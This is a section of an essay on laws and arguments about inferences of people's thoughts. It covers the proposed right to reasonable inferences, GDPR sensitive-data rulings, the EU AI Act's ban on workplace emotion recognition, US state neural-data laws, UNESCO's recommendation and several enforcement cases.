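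In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt propose regulating the inferences drawn about people. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them than they have for data they supplied. They blame this partly on the EU's highest court, which had interpreted data protection law as a way to check the data used in a decision. Under that interpretation, an exam candidate could use the law to check that his script was complete but not to dispute the mark.

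Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference. An insurer that wanted to raise Alice's premium because she had written "again" would fail the reliability test. A retailer with a perfect pregnancy detector would pass that test but could still fail the first two, so the proposal can rule out a true inference.

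Much depends on which inferences count as high-risk, and the article defines them inconsistently. Its introduction includes inferences that either invade privacy or are hard to verify and used for important decisions. A later passage requires both conditions, which would exempt an accurate, easily verified inference however invasive it was. The first version would protect mental privacy better. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that companies could resist either version by claiming that their methods are trade secrets.

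### Everyone infers what others think

One objection to a right against having one's thoughts inferred is that people infer each other's thoughts all the time. Alice's manager may wonder whether she is really ill, and a good friend tries to guess how she feels. A conclusion is the work of whoever draws it, so it seems odd for Alice to own one that somebody else reached. A right not to be understood would be a right to control other people's minds. In the United States, companies could also challenge a ban on inference under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court treated creating information as a kind of speech in 2011.

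Defenders of mental privacy usually reply that AI differs from a perceptive friend in scale, permanence and power, and that people cannot hide from it. These differences are real, but some of them justify limits only on what happens to an inference after it is made.

A colleague can think about only a few people, while a model can cheaply profile millions. This scale is dangerous because it lets a company list all its customers who seem to be pregnant. If one guess wrongs nobody, a million similar guesses don't obviously wrong anybody either. The danger is therefore a reason to stop the company from compiling and keeping the list, and only indirectly a reason to stop a shop assistant or chatbot from noticing that one customer is pregnant.

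The permanence of stored inferences is an even weaker argument against inferring thoughts. A colleague will forget Alice's bad morning, but a user model may keep a record of it for years. Deleting the inference solves this problem, if the deletion works. Permanence is therefore no objection to a system that uses a guess to improve one email and then deletes it.

Where power is unequal, limits on use may not be enough, because misuse is hard to prove. Even if a law forbids employers to act on what they infer about a worker's health, an employer who infers that a woman is pregnant and denies her a promotion can give another reason. Many countries discourage or prohibit interviewers from asking about pregnancy, although banning discrimination would be enough if everyone obeyed the ban. The same reasoning can justify banning the inference itself where the person can't easily leave and nobody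 could detect the misuse.

The best argument for limiting inference is that people have no way to hide from it. They can hide their thoughts from each other by keeping a straight face or changing the subject, but this doesn't work on a model that uses clues they don't recognise. Knowing that a model might read their thoughts can make people censor themselves, even before anyone uses what it infers. If the provider promises to discard the inferences, that might restore much of their freedom, but they can't inspect its servers to check whether it does.

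These replies justify strict limits on keeping, sharing and using inferences, and outright bans where one side has power over the other or goes looking for secrets, but they don't justify a general right to stop others from drawing conclusions. A general ban would also be hard to apply to a chat model, which can form estimates of its user without being asked. A law can forbid a company to build a system for making such guesses, to record them or to act on them, but preventing the model from forming them while it processes a message would be much harder.

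### Laws on measured and inferred thoughts

Legislators have mostly written rules for particular kinds of data, so a thought measured by a device may be protected differently from the same thought inferred from a chat. The table compares four laws with the neurotechnology recommendation adopted in November 2025 by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

| Law or standard | Measured from the nervous system | Inferred from other data | Position in December 2026 |
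| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal data, with extra protection for certain subjects | The same | In force |
| EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions | Bans it at work and in education | Bans it for faces, voices and other biometric data, but not for the content of messages | In force |
| California's privacy law | Sensitive data | Personal information if used in a profile, but never neural data | In force |
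| Colorado's privacy law | Sensitive if used to identify people | Sensitive for certain subjects, such as health and religion | In force |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Included | Included | Not binding |

### Sensitive inferences under the GDPR

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health, sexual orientation, political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. A company needs a special justification to process them, such as explicit consent. Wachter and Mittelstadt describe a long dispute over whether ordinary data belongs in these categories when someone could infer something sensitive from it. Some lawyers thought this depended on the company's intention. On this view, a pizzeria that delivers to a drug treatment centre would hold health data only if it meant to draw conclusions about its customers' health. Others thought the inference had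 to be reliable, so attendance at union events wouldn't count as data about union membership.

In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled whether data counts as sensitive when it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Lithuania required certain officials to declare their private interests and published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The court ruled that data belongs to the special categories, which get extra legal protection, if it can reveal such a fact through "comparison or deduction". In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that this protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, although the customer might have been buying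 them for somebody else.

In the EU, a guess that Alice has a lasting illness can count as health data even if it is wrong. An inference that she feels under pressure or plans to resign usually gets only the ordinary protection for personal data. The GDPR's list of special categories reflects histories of discrimination and was never meant to cover all private thoughts, so it includes an intention to vote for a party but not an intention to leave a husband.

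Interpreting the list broadly creates a problem that Solove thinks has no easy solution. If data is sensitive whenever somebody could infer something sensitive from it, nearly all data is sensitive, including a question about hotel fridges. But if inferences don't count, companies can get around the protection by inferring whatever they aren't allowed to ask.

People's rights over inferences have become somewhat stronger since Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, if a lender relies heavily on the score. The restriction therefore applied to the company that produced the score as well as to the lender that used it. In 2025 the court ruled that a company can't refuse to explain an automated decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information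 to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Neither ruling requires the advance justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt want.

The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its technology laws. A draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The European Commission dropped this restriction before it published the proposal. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In early December, the European Parliament still had to agree, so none of these changes was law.

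One disputed part of the proposal concerns people's requests for access to their own data, which are often the only way to find out what has been inferred about them. Netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. It mentions Uber drivers, who have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

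### The ban on reading emotions at work

The AI Act contains the EU's clearest limit on inference itself. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the system is accurate and the worker consents. This fits the argument from unequal power, because employees and pupils can rarely refuse, and employers and schools could easily hide how they used the results.

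Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. An employer may not use a camera to detect that Alice is resentful, but software that infers this from the wording of her emails falls outside the ban, though the GDPR still applies to it. If the aim is to protect her thoughts, the ban restricts the wrong source, since her emails are probably better evidence of resentment than her face. The ban's text also mentions only emotions, whereas the Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes intentions.

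The guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. An employer can't justify monitoring general stress or burnout as a safety measure. Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion under the Act, so a system may warn a lorry driver who is falling asleep. A call centre may analyse the anger of its customers but not the anger of its staff.

Emotion recognition is legal in many other settings, where the Act treats it as high-risk. The AI part of the omnibus became law in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, to 2 December 2027, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. Heuking (2026) notes that it kept the existing category of prohibited practices and added to it. The additions concern AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child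 sexual abuse material, rather than systems that infer thoughts, and took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case. Most specific rules therefore come from the states.

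California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or similar traits. The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that people who ask to see their data are entitled to see these inferences, including those the company drew itself, but not the algorithm that produced them. The right to delete is weaker because it covers only information that a business collected *from* a person, which on a literal reading excludes the business's own inferences.

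Since January 2025, the law has also listed neural data as sensitive, which gives people a right to limit some uses of it. It defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system and "is not inferred from nonneural information". A conclusion that a customer is anxious may therefore be neural data if a headset company draws it from her brain signals, but can't be if a chatbot draws it from her messages. The chatbot's conclusion could still be sensitive as another kind of data, such as health information, but a passing worry or a plan to resign would probably be ordinary personal information.

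Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024 as a form of "biological data", which the law limits to data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people. The law may therefore not protect the brain data collected by a headset that estimates its owner's mood if the data isn't used, or intended to be used, to identify her.

Colorado's older rules on inference are more useful. Since 2023, companies have generally needed consent for "sensitive data inferences", which include inferences about a person's health, religion, sexual orientation or ethnic origin. They don't need consent for people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and they delete the inference within 24 hours, don't share it, and use it only for the stated purpose. Under this exception, a chatbot could use a guess about Alice's health to improve her email if it deleted the guess within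 24 hours. This time limit is close to the expiry that Monteiro and colleagues propose. However, Colorado's law doesn't protect people in their role as employees, and its list of sensitive inferences doesn't include Alice's feelings about work.

Solove criticises many states' definitions for covering only the central nervous system. Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, for example, protects measurements of the brain and spinal cord but not of the nerves in the arm, which some wristbands measure to detect intended hand movements. California may go further for employees. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (August 2026) reported that the state was moving to regulate workplace neurotechnology, including devices that predict when people are likely to be productive.

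### UNESCO's wider definition

According to a guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions, UNESCO's recommendation covers both neural data and other data from which someone could infer a mental state, because the two raise similar ethical problems. The guide's examples of the second kind are eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. These all come from the body, so it is less clear whether the recommendation covers someone's chats, though chats fit the general description.

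Under the recommendation, governments should make workplace neurotechnology strictly voluntary, with a right to stop at any time. Employers couldn't collect or use either type of data for purposes workers hadn't agreed to, and would need workers' explicit approval to share it outside the business. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, governments should also ban manipulative uses of neural data in recommender systems and restrict its use for nudging people. These limits on use would matter more if the recommendation were binding. Inside Privacy suggests it may still influence later laws, as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the AI Act.

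### Enforcement

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator, later bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and chose the free licence. Emotiv kept his recordings in its cloud, where he couldn't see them without paying, and its terms allowed it to share them for purposes he hadn't specifically approved. Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour in August 2023, which *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026) calls a world first. José Muñoz, who wrote the article and had contributed to a legal brief supporting Girardi, argues that laws should regulate brain data according to how companies use it rather than where it comes from. The case fits his argument because Girardi put on the headset himself and objected to Emotiv keeping and sharing the recordings.

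Regulators have also punished companies over data from which others could infer sensitive facts. Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. It reasoned in part that merely using Grindr suggests something about a person's sexual orientation. Netzpolitik.org reported in October 2026 that a Microsoft subsidiary has to pay a record fine over sensitive Grindr data. In California, the health website Healthline agreed in 2025 to pay $1.55 million after the attorney general alleged, among other things, that it gave advertisers the titles of articles people had read, some of which suggested that the reader had just been diagnosed. Chatbots that leak conversation titles to trackers raise much the same problem.

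These companies had all shared data, but an Austrian case involved an inference that the company hadn't passed on to anyone. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. One man learned that it had linked him to a party he found offensive. He said he was upset and felt exposed because it had kept such a record, and he asked for €1,000. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that breaking the GDPR doesn't in itself entitle a person to compensation. He would have to show that he had suffered damage, but the damage could be purely emotional and didn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Someone upset by an accurate inference could presumably make the same claim.

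The ban on inferring emotions has a much shorter record. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* lists no formal enforcement of any of the AI Act's bans by April 2026. National authorities were due to gain powers to inspect and fine companies that August. They may still struggle to find violations, because a worker who doesn't know that software has assessed her mood has no reason to complain.
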